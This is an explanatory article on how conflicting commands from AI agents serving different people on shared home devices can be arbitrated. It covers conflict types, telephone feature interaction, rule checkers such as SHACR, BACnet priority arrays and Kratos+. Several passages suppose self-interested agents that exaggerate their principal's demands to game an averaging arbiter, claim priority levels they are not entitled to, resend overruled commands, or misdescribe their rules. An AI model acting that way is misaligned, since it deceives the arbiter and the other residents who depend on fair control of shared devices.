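# Arbitrating conflicting commands from AI agents that serve different people on shared devices

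## How several agents come to command one device

Arbitration between AI agents means deciding what a device does when programs that work for different people send it conflicting commands. The devices are ordinary ones, such as thermostats, door locks, home batteries and car chargers. Several people or companies may have an interest in the same device, and each can now have software that acts on that interest without asking first. If one program tells a thermostat to hold 22 degrees and another tells it to hold 19, a rule, a person or an accident of timing will determine the temperature.

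Here, an agent is software that pursues goals for a person or organisation, called its principal, and can send commands to devices without approval of each step. A device is shared if agents of more than one principal can command it. Two agents conflict when no outcome fulfils the commands or goals of both, and the arbiter is the person, program or rule that then decides.

Engineers and researchers have proposed six broad ways to settle conflicts: looking for them before they happen, ranking the agents in a fixed order, giving one agent sole control for a limited time, calculating a compromise, letting the agents negotiate, and asking the people concerned. They suit different kinds of conflict, so it helps to know first who can command what and how their commands can clash.

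### A flat with six agents

In a hypothetical rented flat with a thermostat, a smart lock on the front door and a home battery, the three residents and the landlord each have an agent. The company that sold the battery runs an energy service that charges and discharges it, and the grid operator runs a demand-response programme, in which customers' equipment uses less or more power when the grid needs it to.

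| Agent | What its principal wants | Devices it can command |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's agent | A warm flat while Tom works from home | Thermostat, lock |
| Ruth's agent | A cool flat and a locked door while Ruth sleeps after night shifts | Thermostat, lock |
| Amir's agent | A low energy bill, since the contract is in Amir's name | Thermostat, battery |
| Landlord's agent | No damp, no burst pipes, access for repairs | Thermostat, lock |
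| Vendor's energy service | Power bought cheaply and sold dear | Battery |
| Grid operator's programme | Lower consumption at peak hours | Thermostat, battery |

All six programs fit the definition of an agent, though not all of them need a language model. The grid operator's program could be a few lines of code that lower the temperature when it receives a signal, and the thermostat could not distinguish its commands from those of a language model.

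Each of these wishes is reasonable, and nobody in the table has authority over all the others. The landlord owns the thermostat, Amir pays for the energy, Tom and Ruth live with the temperature, and the grid operator owns nothing in the flat.

### Outside agents gain access

Manufacturers and utilities have controlled household equipment remotely for years. Now a resident's general-purpose AI agent can do so too. On 16 September 2026, Google announced Home MCP, which opens the Google Home platform to agents from other companies. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* (Li, 2026) lists Hermes, OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude and Google's own Antigravity as agents that can use it, along with any other agent that can use the same protocol.

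That protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The outside system runs an MCP server, which according to Google's *MCP Reference* acts as a proxy between the system and the AI application. The server offers the agent a set of tools, which are operations such as reading the room temperature or changing the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat is meant to hold. When the agent requests one of these operations, the server passes the request on and translates the reply into a form the agent can process. Because agents share the same standard, Google does not have to build a separate connection for each one.

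Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that an agent connected to Google Home can access every device in the home, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, and its event history. Google blocks agents from unlocking doors. Its developer documentation also warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent.

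Few households can use any of this yet. Early access is limited to US subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month, and works only in English. Not all of these subscribers had access on the day of the announcement, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* that the early build would arrive "in the coming weeks". Setup also takes technical skill. According to Constantin, the user has to create a project on Google's cloud service, enable the programming interface for the home, configure a consent screen and obtain credentials for the agent. Google suggests that users ask the agent to do this.

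Home Assistant, a home-automation platform that people can run on their own hardware, also has an MCP server. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* gives set-up instructions for five clients, including Claude and ChatGPT. The server's device-control tools reach only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. A broader set of tools can read all logs and history and "perform any action", but only an agent that signs in through an administrator's account can use it. The owner can also restrict the server's main address to read-only tools. The owner's settings therefore determine whether an agent can operate a lock, whereas Google has decided this for everyone.

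According to the same instructions, Claude asks the user for permission before it calls any of Home Assistant's tools. A program that asks every time does not quite meet the definition of an agent given above, and a resident who has to approve each change may well notice that a flatmate has just made the opposite one. Unnoticed conflicts become likely once people stop approving each step.

Both platforms give different users and agents different permissions. In the Google Home app, a household can make someone an "Admin" or a "Member", and CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025) describes how the owner can tailor a Member's access for family, roommates or guests. These permissions can keep a guest's agent away from the cameras, but they don't arbitrate between Tom's agent and Ruth's agent if both are allowed to change the setpoint. The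 Home Assistant instructions contain no rule for two connected agents that send different commands to one device.

### Five types of conflict

Telecommunications engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for longer, because several automatic functions often adjust the same radio equipment. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) applies that experience to AI agents that run networks and sorts their conflicts into five types. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is dated 10 June 2026 and expires on 12 December 2026, and readers may cite it only as work in progress. Much of its classification is based on earlier publications by the European standards body ETSI, so it is better supported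 than its status suggests. The draft's examples all come from networks, so this section takes its household examples from the flat.

Janz and colleagues first distinguish agents that act from agents that only observe and report. A reporting agent can cause a conflict only through agents that act on its information. This distinction makes Google's launch less worrying, because its early testers mostly built tools that can't conflict with another agent's commands. The tools summarise camera footage, answer questions from the device history, speak messages through a loudspeaker and display a custom dashboard. Conflicts become more likely when agents control the thermostat.

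A hard contradiction is a pair of demands that no plan or order of events can satisfy together. In the draft's example, one agent must keep the data rate in a radio cell below 5 megabits per second and another must keep it above 8. In the flat, the landlord's agent caps the setpoint at 20 degrees while Tom's agent requires at least 21. The arbiter can refuse one of the demands, send it back to the principal it came from, or apply a priority rule.

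In a soft contradiction, two goals compete but don't rule each other out. Janz and colleagues consider this the most common type in operation, though they give no count. For example, Tom's agent has to keep the temperature at 21 degrees during working hours, and Amir's has to keep the month's bill under a ceiling. Both succeed in a mild February but not in a cold one, and nobody can tell on the first of the month which it will be. The battery is a variant in which the conflict is over a limited resource. The vendor's service plans to sell the stored energy at six in the evening, and Amir's agent plans to run the flat on it from seven. Soft contradictions can be settled by compromise, such as half a degree less heat, part of the battery's charge, or a payment.

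Ordering conflicts arise when two agents act on the same device and the result depends on which goes first. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. The grid operator's programme lowers the current setpoint by 2 degrees, and Tom's agent sets it to 21. If the programme goes first, the setpoint drops to 18 and then rises to 21, so the grid gets no relief. If Tom's agent goes first, the setpoint rises to 21 and then drops to 19. Both may also read the setpoint as 20 at the same moment. If Tom's agent then writes 21 and the programme, still using the old reading, writes 18, the final setpoint is one that neither order would have produced. Databases have the same problem, and the solution is also the same, which is to queue the commands and use a priority or policy to set their order.

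In a conflict through effects, two agents command different devices and both commands succeed, but the effect of one defeats the purpose of the other. Janz and colleagues give the example of a function that tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving function that undoes the gain. In the flat, the grid operator's programme turns down the heating at six o'clock. The living room cools, Tom's agent switches on an electric heater through a smart plug, and consumption returns to its earlier level or rises above it. This is a feature interaction, in which the presence of one function changes how another behaves. Engineers first studied such interactions in telephone networks. The draft ranks this type of conflict as the most difficult of the five because the clash occurs in the running system and appears in no specification.

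In the last type of conflict, a command clashes with a standing setting that no agent is currently requesting. For example, the battery's installer configured it never to fall below a fifth of its charge, but the vendor's service orders a full discharge when prices peak. The service has nobody to bargain with, and the person who chose the setting may have left the company. One remedy is to give the setting an owner and a reason. Amir's agent could adopt it as a reserve against power cuts, for instance, and negotiate over it like any other goal. The other remedy is to make a fixed rule about whether standing settings outrank commands.

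### Conflicts on paper and conflicts in operation

Janz and colleagues also divide conflicts of all five types into two kinds. Some can be seen by inspecting the agents' goals and plans, while others emerge only when the system tries to meet all the goals at once. In the researchers' view, this division tends to matter more than the type when choosing a remedy.

A program can find the contradiction between the landlord's cap and Tom's minimum by comparing them before either agent sends a command. The same program would miss the conflict between the heater and the thermostat, because those commands go to two different devices. To catch that conflict, it would also need a model of how the flat warms, cools and consumes power. Network engineers use this kind of model, called a "digital twin", to test combinations of actions before committing to one. The alternative is to run the commands and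 measure the damage afterwards, which may be tolerable if the living room ends up lukewarm but is much less so if a door stands open all night.

Goals can also combine into a demand that nobody has stated. Tom's agent must hold 21 degrees until six, Amir's must avoid expensive power, and the grid operator's programme cuts consumption from four. Together these imply that somebody should heat the flat in the early afternoon. No agent has that goal, and the residents discover the need for it when the room is cold at five. Janz and colleagues point out that a system that checks only for visible conflicts misses most soft contradictions and conflicts through effects, and they judge soft contradictions to be the most common kind.

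The types apply fairly well to a home. The remedies need more care, because the draft relies on "management domains", units that hold the authoritative record of a network's state and enforce their own policies. A network operator can simply create such a unit, but in the flat, who would run it is itself in dispute.

### Different principals, one principal, several users

That dispute depends on the agents serving different people, as they do in the flat. If Tom had two agents of his own, one for the heating and one for household spending, their commands could still clash in any of the five ways. But both would answer to Tom, who could decide which goal comes first, and neither would serve him better by misleading the other.

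In another arrangement, one agent serves several users. For example, once a home has opted in to Gemini for Home, Google's household assistant, everyone in it can use the features. If Tom asks for 22 degrees and Ruth asks for 19, the same program receives both requests. It has to choose between them, but the thermostat gets only one command, and the program has access to everything either of them has asked it for.

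Experiments mostly use one of these simpler arrangements, either several agents with a single principal or, as in many tests of language models, one agent with several users. Their results apply only partly to the flat. A test with one agent and several users can show whether a model weighs Tom's comfort against Ruth's sleep sensibly. The users in such a test may exaggerate, but the agent isn't acting for one against another, as Tom's own agent would be. If the arbiter averages the requests, Tom's agent can get him a warmer room by asking for 24 degrees when he would be content with 21, and Ruth's agent can exaggerate in the other direction. Tom's agent may also hold information about his health or working hours that it has good reason not to share with the landlord's agent. A shared assistant can carry out its own decision, but an arbiter among separate agents needs a way to make the losing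 agent comply. Otherwise, that agent can send its command again a minute later.

A home can contain all these arrangements at once. If the residents install Gemini for Home, it becomes the seventh agent in the flat and serves three people who disagree. Tom may ask it for a temperature that his own agent is already changing.

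## The case for finding conflicts before they happen

Engineers who favour settling conflicts before any agent sends a command treat a clash between two automatic functions as a design fault. They want it found and corrected while there is still time to ask people what they wanted. A correction at that stage may require only an edit to a rule. Once the commands have gone out, a program has to choose between them within moments, usually with little information about the purpose of either.

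### Features that worked alone and failed together

This view comes from telephony. In the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges made it possible to add functions such as call forwarding to basic telephone service (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). Engineers call each added function a feature, hence the term feature interaction. Telephone features were especially prone to interactions because they all modified the same thing, a call between people.

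For a long time, experienced designers could spot troublesome interactions between features themselves, because there were few features and the company behind the basic system had usually written them too (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002, *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*). By the end of the 1980s, industry and universities had recognised feature interaction as a serious problem, and from 1992 researchers held regular workshops on it.

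Lesaint, Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem*, give a simple example of a conflict. A customer subscribes to do-not-disturb, which blocks incoming calls, and to call logging, which records them. Each incoming call passes through the customer's features one after the other. If do-not-disturb comes first, the blocked call never reaches the logging feature and goes unrecorded. If logging comes first, it records the call before do-not-disturb blocks it. Both features are correct, and both do their job in this second order.

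Reordering doesn't always help. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field, describes a customer who has both call waiting and forwarding-when-busy. When a second call arrives, the telephone can either alert the customer or forward the call, so one of the two features fails. In another example, the features belong to different people. Alice's telephone refuses to place calls to Carol, Bob's forwards calls to Carol when he is busy, and Alice rings Bob while he is busy. Either the call reaches Carol despite Alice's screening, or Bob's forwarding fails. This is close to the situation in the flat, where each agent serves a different person.

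Engineers could not test every combination of features. Hay and Atlee (2000) point out in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions* that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so methods that spell out how each combination should behave break down in systems with hundreds of features. Ten features form 45 pairs but 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

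### Design-time, run-time and hybrid methods

Calder and colleagues divide the remedies by when they apply. Design-time methods look for interactions while engineers are developing the features. Run-time methods work on the live network. Either a program watches and controls the calls, or the features negotiate with each other, as Griffeth and Velthuijsen proposed. Hybrid methods use the results of design-time analysis to guide decisions at run time.

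Many design-time methods rely on formal logic. Engineers state a property that each feature must guarantee, and a program checks whether the guarantee survives when the features run together. Suppose feature F₁ satisfies property φ₁ on its own, and F₂ satisfies φ₂. The question is then whether

F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂

or, in words, whether the combination of the two features satisfies both properties. If the answer is no, they interact. For call logging, the property could be "every incoming call appears in the log", and for do-not-disturb, "the telephone does not ring". With do-not-disturb first, the combination satisfies the second property and violates the first, which a checker can discover before any customer has missed a call.

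The number of possibilities again limits these methods. A combined system can be in so many states that only a few of the methods in the review could examine them all, and the rest examined a selection. Many engineers therefore began with a filter, a check that takes little effort and discards unlikely combinations so that people can study the others closely. As of 2002, there was little evidence that any of this worked. Most experiments were small and used known interactions, although the aim was to find new ones. Calder and colleagues credit formal methods with greatly improving understanding of the problem, but not with solving it.

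Run-time methods could handle features that nobody had analysed in advance, but they had so little information that many of them resolved a conflict by ending the call. The reviewers thought this might be acceptable, since losing a single call would at most annoy the users. A home has no equally harmless default. Switching off the heating can let a pipe freeze, and a lock has to be either open or closed. Early detection is therefore more attractive for homes than it was for telephones.

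### Putting features in order

Distributed Feature Composition, which Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave devised at the end of 1996, avoids many interactions through the structure of the system. Each feature is a separate module, and a call passes through a chain of them. The telephone company publishes a catalogue of features with constraints on how customers may combine them. A precedence constraint, written i ≺ j, requires feature i to come before feature j if the customer has both. An exclusion constraint forbids a customer from having both. Designers write these constraints for pairs of features, so a catalogue of twenty gives them at most 190 pairs to consider instead of a million combinations. But a constraint on pairs can't describe an interaction that appears only when three features are combined.

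According to the project's own history, *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team used the method to deliver eleven advanced features in two months for the first customer trial of CallVantage, an AT&T internet telephone service that later served 100,000 customers. A Java standard for internet telephony has also incorporated the method.

Customers can request a set of features for which no order satisfies all the constraints. Lesaint and colleagues call handling such requests the feature subscription problem. To check a request, the program represents each feature as a point and each precedence as an arrow. The request is consistent if the arrows never form a loop. An exclusion becomes a pair of opposite arrows, i ≺ j and j ≺ i, which form a loop. The check is easy, taking time proportional to the number of features and constraints.

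If there is a loop, the program has to drop at least one of the customer's features or preferred orderings. Each has a weight that reflects its importance to the customer, and the program looks for the consistent request with the highest total weight. It always keeps the catalogue's own constraints.

The three features in this example come from the researchers' sample catalogue, but the weights are invented. A customer wants call screening (weight 5), call logging (3) and call forwarding (2), and would like screening to come before forwarding (2). The full request is worth 12. The catalogue requires logging to come before screening and forbids combining logging with forwarding, so the request is inconsistent.

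| What the customer gives up | Is the rest consistent? | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | – |
| Screening | No, logging and forwarding still exclude each other | – |
| Forwarding | Yes | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Logging | Yes | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 |

The best choice is to drop logging, even though the customer values it more than forwarding. Dropping forwarding would also make the preference for screening before forwarding irrelevant, for a total loss of value of 4, compared with 3 for dropping logging.

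Lesaint and colleagues prove that finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large request. With only a dozen features, a household's system could still try all 4,096 subsets in an instant. The weights would be a bigger problem. In telephony they come from one customer, but Tom, Ruth and Amir would each have their own, and the method has no rule for combining them.

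### Checking the rules of a home

Most home automation consists of rules with a trigger, a condition and an action, such as "At nine, if Tom is at home, set the thermostat to 21." A checker can compare this rule with one from Ruth's agent that sets the thermostat to 19 at nine if Ruth is asleep. Both rules command the same device, the values differ, and Tom can be at home while Ruth sleeps, so the rules contradict each other directly.

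Other conflicts arise when the physical effects of one rule trigger another. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a heater that warms a room until another rule opens a motorised window. The room cools, the heater starts again, and the cycle repeats, wasting energy. In a longer chain, one rule starts a robot vacuum cleaner, which sets off the motion sensor in the hall. A second rule treats the movement as a sign that someone is home, and a third unlocks the front door of the empty apartment. Nobody could find this conflict by reading the three rules, because none of them states that a vacuum cleaner sets off motion sensors.

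SHACR is a prototype that supplies the missing facts. It stores the home as a graph, with rooms, devices and rules as points and the relations between them as arrows. The most important arrows record physical effects, such as a heater affecting the room temperature or a smart plug cutting power to a camera. For each apartment, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph and passes it to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which identifies conflicting rules and explains the cause to the user. The model then proposes a repair from a short list of permitted changes, such as an extra condition or a different priority. It may not delete rules, and no change takes effect until the user approves it.

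In Marghalani and colleagues' final design, the language model detects conflicts, although they describe the detection as deterministic. An earlier version used fixed database queries instead and could find only direct contradictions.

The team tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. The rules came from public collections for Home Assistant and Samsung's SmartThings, with some adaptation, and 88 of them were involved in a conflict. The team compared SHACR with two language models, which were given only the text of the rules, and two checkers from 2019, IoTC² and VISCR. Neither checker has public code, so the team rebuilt both from their published descriptions, and the originals might have done better.

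| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115 harmless rules) |
|---|---|---|
| VISCR, rebuilt | 33 | 14 |
| IoTC², rebuilt | 38 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rule text only | 42 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule text only | 56 | 24 |
| SHACR, no examples | 70 | 20 |
| SHACR, seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

The gain from the graph is convincing, since it cut total errors from 60 to 38 with the same language model. IoTC² found about as many rules as there were direct contradictions and missed the 50 that conflicted in other ways, as one would expect of a checker that only compares commands.

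The last row deserves less trust because four of the seven examples showed harmless rules and targeted the false alarms from the earlier run on the same apartments. The researchers expect precision to be less than perfect outside their test. Without examples, SHACR found only 16 of the 31 conflicts that run through a shared variable such as temperature, like the one between the heater and the window. The apartments also had fewer than three rules each on average, so the test barely covers the problem of exploding combinations. A home with hundreds of devices has too many possible paths between rules for an exhaustive check, as Xia notes in *Rule Conflict Detection and Resolution Technology in Smart Home IoT*.

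The evaluation covers only detection, so we don't know how well the repairs work. After a repair, the system checks whether the two rules still send contradictory commands to a shared device. The heater and window rules never did that, so this check can't confirm that a repair has ended their loop.

Some of the older checkers' false alarms arose because residents sometimes want commands to conflict, a difficulty that more computing power won't remove. For example, the checkers were misled by a rule that unlocks the door when there is smoke, overriding the rule that locks it when everyone is out. Zave stresses that many interactions are useful and gives an example in which a checker couldn't tell from the settings alone whether the interaction is wanted. Alice forwards calls to Bob, and Bob forwards calls to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice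 should go on to Carol's telephone. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while Bob is on holiday, the call should stop there, because Carol is Bob's secretary.

### Private code and improvising agents

All these methods assume that someone can inspect the functions. In telephony, that assumption was already doubtful once governments opened the networks to competitors. Reiff-Marganiec argues that interactions in such a market can't be resolved at design time, because companies keep their code and documentation private and an operator may first encounter a rival's feature when it is already running. Calder and colleagues reach the same conclusion for services from different providers, and expect design-time checks to remain useful mainly within one company's own services.

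The flat has this problem too. The battery vendor earns money from its trading strategy and has little reason to show it to Amir's agent. The landlord's agent may hold plans the landlord would rather not share with tenants. SHACR's design also assumes the occupants are not adversaries, so it offers little protection against an agent that submits a misleading description of its rules.

Language-model agents add a difficulty that telephone engineers did not face, because even a secretive vendor's feature followed a fixed program. Tom's agent may have only the instruction to keep Tom comfortable. On a cold evening it might raise the setpoint, switch on the electric heater or suggest a jumper, and the next evening it might choose differently. No fixed rule links the cold room to the heater. The agent chooses its action at the time, so access to its code wouldn't help much in predicting what it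 will do.

### Checking commands instead of programs

Defenders of early detection can reply that checking an agent's commands doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. A gateway between the agents and the devices can examine each proposed command before it takes effect and reject any that breaks a stated limit. Google's ban on agents unlocking doors is a simple limit of this kind, and it applies regardless of the agent's reasoning.

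Hay and Atlee developed a version of this for telephone features. Each feature comes with invariants, which are conditions that must always be true, and the system blocks any step that would violate one. For example, an emergency-call feature can include the invariant that no one may put the call on hold. If another company later invents a feature with its own way of holding calls, the ban covers it too, as long as the new feature declares its action as a form of hold.

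The same condition applies in the flat, where a 20-degree limit on the thermostat doesn't restrict the electric heater. A limit on the living room's temperature could cover the heater, but only if the gateway has a record that turning on this smart plug heats the room. Shared protocols such as MCP make commands easier to intercept, but they don't supply that record. Calder and colleagues warned in 2002 that standardising the form of messages between services would not prevent interactions, because a checker also needs a description of what the messages do.

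A program can also compare limits in advance without seeing anyone's code. Suppose each agent declares the lowest and highest setpoint it will accept. A setpoint that suits everyone exists if and only if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. If Tom's agent declares 21 to 23 degrees, Amir's 17 to 21 and the landlord's 16 to 20, the highest minimum is 21 and the lowest maximum is 20, so no setpoint suits all three. The program needs only one pass through the list, however many agents there are. The calculation becomes harder when limits link several devices or extend over time, as with a ceiling on the monthly bill.

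Commands can also clash when no limit is at stake. Calder and colleagues describe Dave Marples and Evan Magill's manager for telephone networks, which needs no information about the features beyond the messages they send. It assumes a conflict whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event, then tries the possible responses and undoes those it rejects. Software can undo a message that has not yet left the exchange. A gateway could likewise hold back two commands to the thermostat and compare them, but it could not undo heating that had already happened.

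Some of the analysis can still happen early. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) developed two hybrid methods for companies that "cannot or will not exchange information". In a home, a hybrid method could study the devices in advance instead of the agents. Someone would record once that the heater, the window and the thermostat all affect the living room, and the gateway would check commands more closely whenever two agents commanded any of these devices within the same hour.

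Neither the gateway nor the comparison of limits can determine whether Tom's agent or the landlord's should give way. Hay and Atlee had the same problem with telephone features and resolved it by giving each feature a priority.

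## The case for a fixed order of priority

Giving every feature or agent a rank settles in advance which one wins a conflict, though it doesn't prevent conflicts. Supporters of this approach say that a device can apply a known order in a fraction of a second, and that residents can predict the outcome and check it afterwards. If everyone in a flat knows that a fire alarm outranks a resident and a resident outranks an energy program, nobody has to negotiate over the heating during a fire. The precedence constraints used by telephone engineers often let two features operate in turn, but a thermostat can hold only one setpoint, so the lower-ranked command has to wait.

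### BACnet's sixteen levels

In commercial buildings, a scheduling program, a facility manager and a service technician may all command the same equipment, as the OPC Foundation notes in *Command Prioritization*. BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, uses a ranking to decide which command takes effect. ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society behind the standard, reproduces the rules in an official interpretation.

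Each value that several programs can command, such as a setpoint, has a priority array, a table of 16 slots ranked from level 1 (highest) to level 16 (lowest). Each slot contains either one commanded value or Null, meaning there is no command at that level. The device continuously checks for the highest-ranked slot that isn't Null and uses its value. To release control, a program writes Null to the slot it filled. A command that specifies no level goes to level 16.

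If pₖ is the entry at level k and d is a default value stored in the device, the setpoint is

pₘ, where m is the smallest k for which pₖ ≠ Null,

or d if every slot is empty.

Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands and level 2 for automatic ones, according to Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022). But the level names are only suggestions, and Chipkin (2008), an automation engineer, stresses that each site decides how to use the levels.

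Suppose the thermostat in the flat worked this way, with a default of 18 degrees. The fire alarm writes at level 2, residents who adjust the thermostat by hand write at level 8, and Amir's energy program writes at level 15. In a fire, the alarm lowers the setpoint to 5 degrees so that the warm-air heating stops blowing smoke through the rooms. (A real installation would more likely switch off the fan directly.)

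| Event | Level 2: fire | Level 8: manual | Level 15: energy | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commands yet | Null | Null | Null | 18 |
| Energy program writes 20 | Null | Null | 20 | 20 |
| Tom turns the dial to 22 | Null | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Power becomes expensive, energy program writes 17 | Null | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| Fire alarm writes 5 | 5 | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Tom turns the dial to 23 | 5 | 23 | 17 | 5 |
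| Alarm ends and releases level 2 | Null | 23 | 17 | 23 |
| Tom releases level 8 | Null | Null | 17 | 17 |

Two of these commands have no effect when they arrive, but the array keeps them. The energy program's 17-degree command takes effect four steps later, as soon as nothing outranks it, and the program doesn't have to send it again. The array also removes the ordering conflict between writers at different levels. Whether Tom or the energy program writes first, the array ends up with the same entries and produces the same setpoint.

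Manufacturers can depart from this. In Siemens' *Lighting Control*, commands from a room have level 13. The system rejects them while a command at a higher-priority level, such as 8, is in force, and doesn't carry them out later.

ASHRAE (2024) also describes two BACnet tables that run parallel to the priority array, one for the source of each entry and one for the time of the command. Amir could use them to look up which program had set the temperature and when. But the source is a device, a software object or a network address, so if Tom and Ruth use the same dial, the tables won't distinguish between them.

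### Equal ranks and forgotten overrides

The array has one slot per level, so it can't arbitrate between two writers at the same level. The last command overwrites the one before it, and either writer can empty the slot for both, as Chipkin explains. Suppose Tom's and Ruth's agents both write at level 8. Tom's agent writes 22 degrees, and Ruth's replaces it with 19. When Ruth wakes up, her agent releases the slot. The array no longer contains Tom's 22, so the setpoint drops to the energy program's 17.

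Chipkin's remedy is to give each device or program its own level. That is easy for a fire alarm and an energy program, but in the flat it would mean deciding whether Tom outranks Ruth. Agents that specify no level make the problem worse because they all share level 16.

A self-interested agent could also claim a higher level than it deserves. The level is part of the command, and the rules ASHRAE reproduces contain no check on whether the sender is entitled to it. The people who configure an office's programs usually work for the same employer, but in the flat somebody would have to run a gateway that assigns each agent a level and rejects commands sent at any other, even if one could trust a language model to respect its level.

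The other common failure is a forgotten override, a command that displaced another and that nobody has released. If Tom turns the dial to 23 degrees and leaves for a week, the energy program can write 17 every evening without effect. Schneider Electric's support article *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) covers this problem, in which an old command at a higher level prevents a schedule from changing a value. Buildings' *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?* describes a manager who changes the permitted temperature range after a complaint and forgets to change it back. Buildings' *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot* reports that old push-button overrides rarely identify who pressed them and often keep the heating or cooling on far longer than necessary.

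It isn't clear how often this happens in homes. A researcher interviewed in ASHRAE's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* found that only a small subset of users had thermostats that were continuously overridden, and that most thermostats had few overrides. The data came from one manufacturer, and other manufacturers handle overrides differently.

### Kratos and the ranking of residents

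Kratos is an access control system that assigns priorities to the members of a household. *KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) presents the first version, built for Samsung's SmartThings platform. *Who's Controlling My Device?* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2022) presents an extended version, Kratos+, which also works with devices from other manufacturers.

Each resident has a priority number, with 0 the highest. The owner of the system starts at 0. Every user can add others, but only at their own level or below. Residents then use an app to enter demands and restrictions. A demand specifies certain settings, such as a thermostat between 68 and 70 °F, and a restriction limits what another person may do, such as using the lock after midnight. Either can include a time range or depend on whether someone is at home.

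Kratos+ compares the policies for each device. It records a hard conflict if two residents demand ranges that don't overlap, and a soft conflict if the ranges overlap. The outcome then depends on the residents' ranks. These examples are from the paper, with temperatures in Fahrenheit.

| Ranks | Alice's range | Bob's range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice outranks Bob | 60–70 | 75–80 | 60–70 |
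| Alice outranks Bob | 60–70 | 65–75 | 60–70, or 65–70 if Alice agrees |
| Equal | 60–70 | 65–75 | 65–70 |
| Equal | 60–70 | 75–80 | 67–75 if both agree, otherwise a higher-ranking user decides |

If Alice outranks Bob and forbids him to change the thermostat, Kratos+ enforces the restriction and notifies him. When residents of equal rank disagree about a device that can only be on or off, Kratos+ uses a majority vote, which can't settle a disagreement between only two people.

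This goes further than the priority array because it also covers conflicts between people of equal rank. In the flat, the landlord owns the thermostat and would have priority 0, while Tom, Ruth and Amir would presumably share a lower level. If Tom and Ruth couldn't agree on a temperature, Kratos+ would refer the matter to the landlord, which might be unwelcome.

Kratos+ enforces its decisions either by modifying the apps that control the devices or by filtering commands at the router. The router method works even when a manufacturer doesn't let others modify its app, but encryption hides the content of the commands. With this method, Kratos+ can block a guest from using the lock after midnight, but it can't block a thermostat setpoint above 70 °F. Kratos+ also identifies senders by the hardware addresses of their phones and tablets, which would be of little use against an AI agent that sends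 its commands from a company's server.

Before building Kratos+, Sikder and colleagues surveyed 72 people aged 16 to 44, recruited mainly through a university. Of these, 64 had needed to revisit a device's settings because another member of the household had changed them. Three quarters wanted automatic negotiation between people of equal rank. Support for strict ranking was weaker. When a lower-ranking member's policy conflicts with a higher-ranking member's, 33 respondents wanted the system to reject the lower-ranking member's policy, as a simple priority scheme would, while 25 wanted the system to ask the higher-ranking member to consider accommodating it. Those 33 were fewer than half of the respondents who wanted access control.

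For the device tests, 43 people who lived in shared homes formed 14 groups, chose household roles and entered policies for lights, a lock, cameras and a thermostat. The results cover 247 sets of policies in seven scenarios, although the abstract gives a total of 337 individual policies and the introduction also mentions 309. Kratos+ produced a final policy every time, in an average of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds depending on the scenario. It also detected all 50 staged violations, such as a new user changing the lock's code.

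These results show that the software applies its rules reliably and quickly. We can't learn much from them about the rules themselves, because "success" meant that Kratos+ had resolved the conflict as designed. The times almost certainly exclude the wait for people to read a notification and agree to a compromise.

Of the 43 users Sikder and colleagues surveyed, 42 were satisfied with the decisions about demands and all 43 with those about restrictions. But the participants were trying out prepared scenarios, some in pairs, so none of them had to sleep in a room that was too warm because a flatmate had higher priority.

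### Where ranks come from

Kratos starts with ownership, but a household also has parents, children and guests. In the survey, partners and parents were among those given the highest priority, while babysitters, cleaners and temporary guests were near the bottom. The order below parents is less obvious. Sikder and colleagues ranked guests above children when they implemented the first version of Kratos, but the implementation of Kratos+ reversed that order.

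Equipment manufacturers disagree about whether to give priority to the person in the room, who feels the cold. Siemens gives manual commands from the room level 13 and an operator's manual commands level 8, so the operator can overrule the occupants. Beckhoff, another maker of building controls, gives a manual override on site level 7 and a remote one level 8, so the on-site override takes priority. Kratos+ can also take presence into account. In one example, a child's range of 74–76 °F applies when the child is home alone, and the parent's range of 70–72 °F applies when both are home.

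Urgency can justify giving one controller priority over almost all others, and sometimes the law sets that priority. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations, in *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, gives the firefighters' panel "the highest priority of any control point within the building". A firefighter can use it to turn a fan on or off, overriding even the automatic devices that protect the building from frost or overheating. The only exceptions are electrical disconnects that the wiring code requires. Each switch has an "auto" position, and other controls can operate the equipment only when the switch is in that position, so the panel shows who is in charge.

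Designers don't all rank emergencies the same way, though. Prairie View A&M University's *Command Priority* lists five priority levels for its building controls, with the operator at the top, above smoke control and emergency programs.

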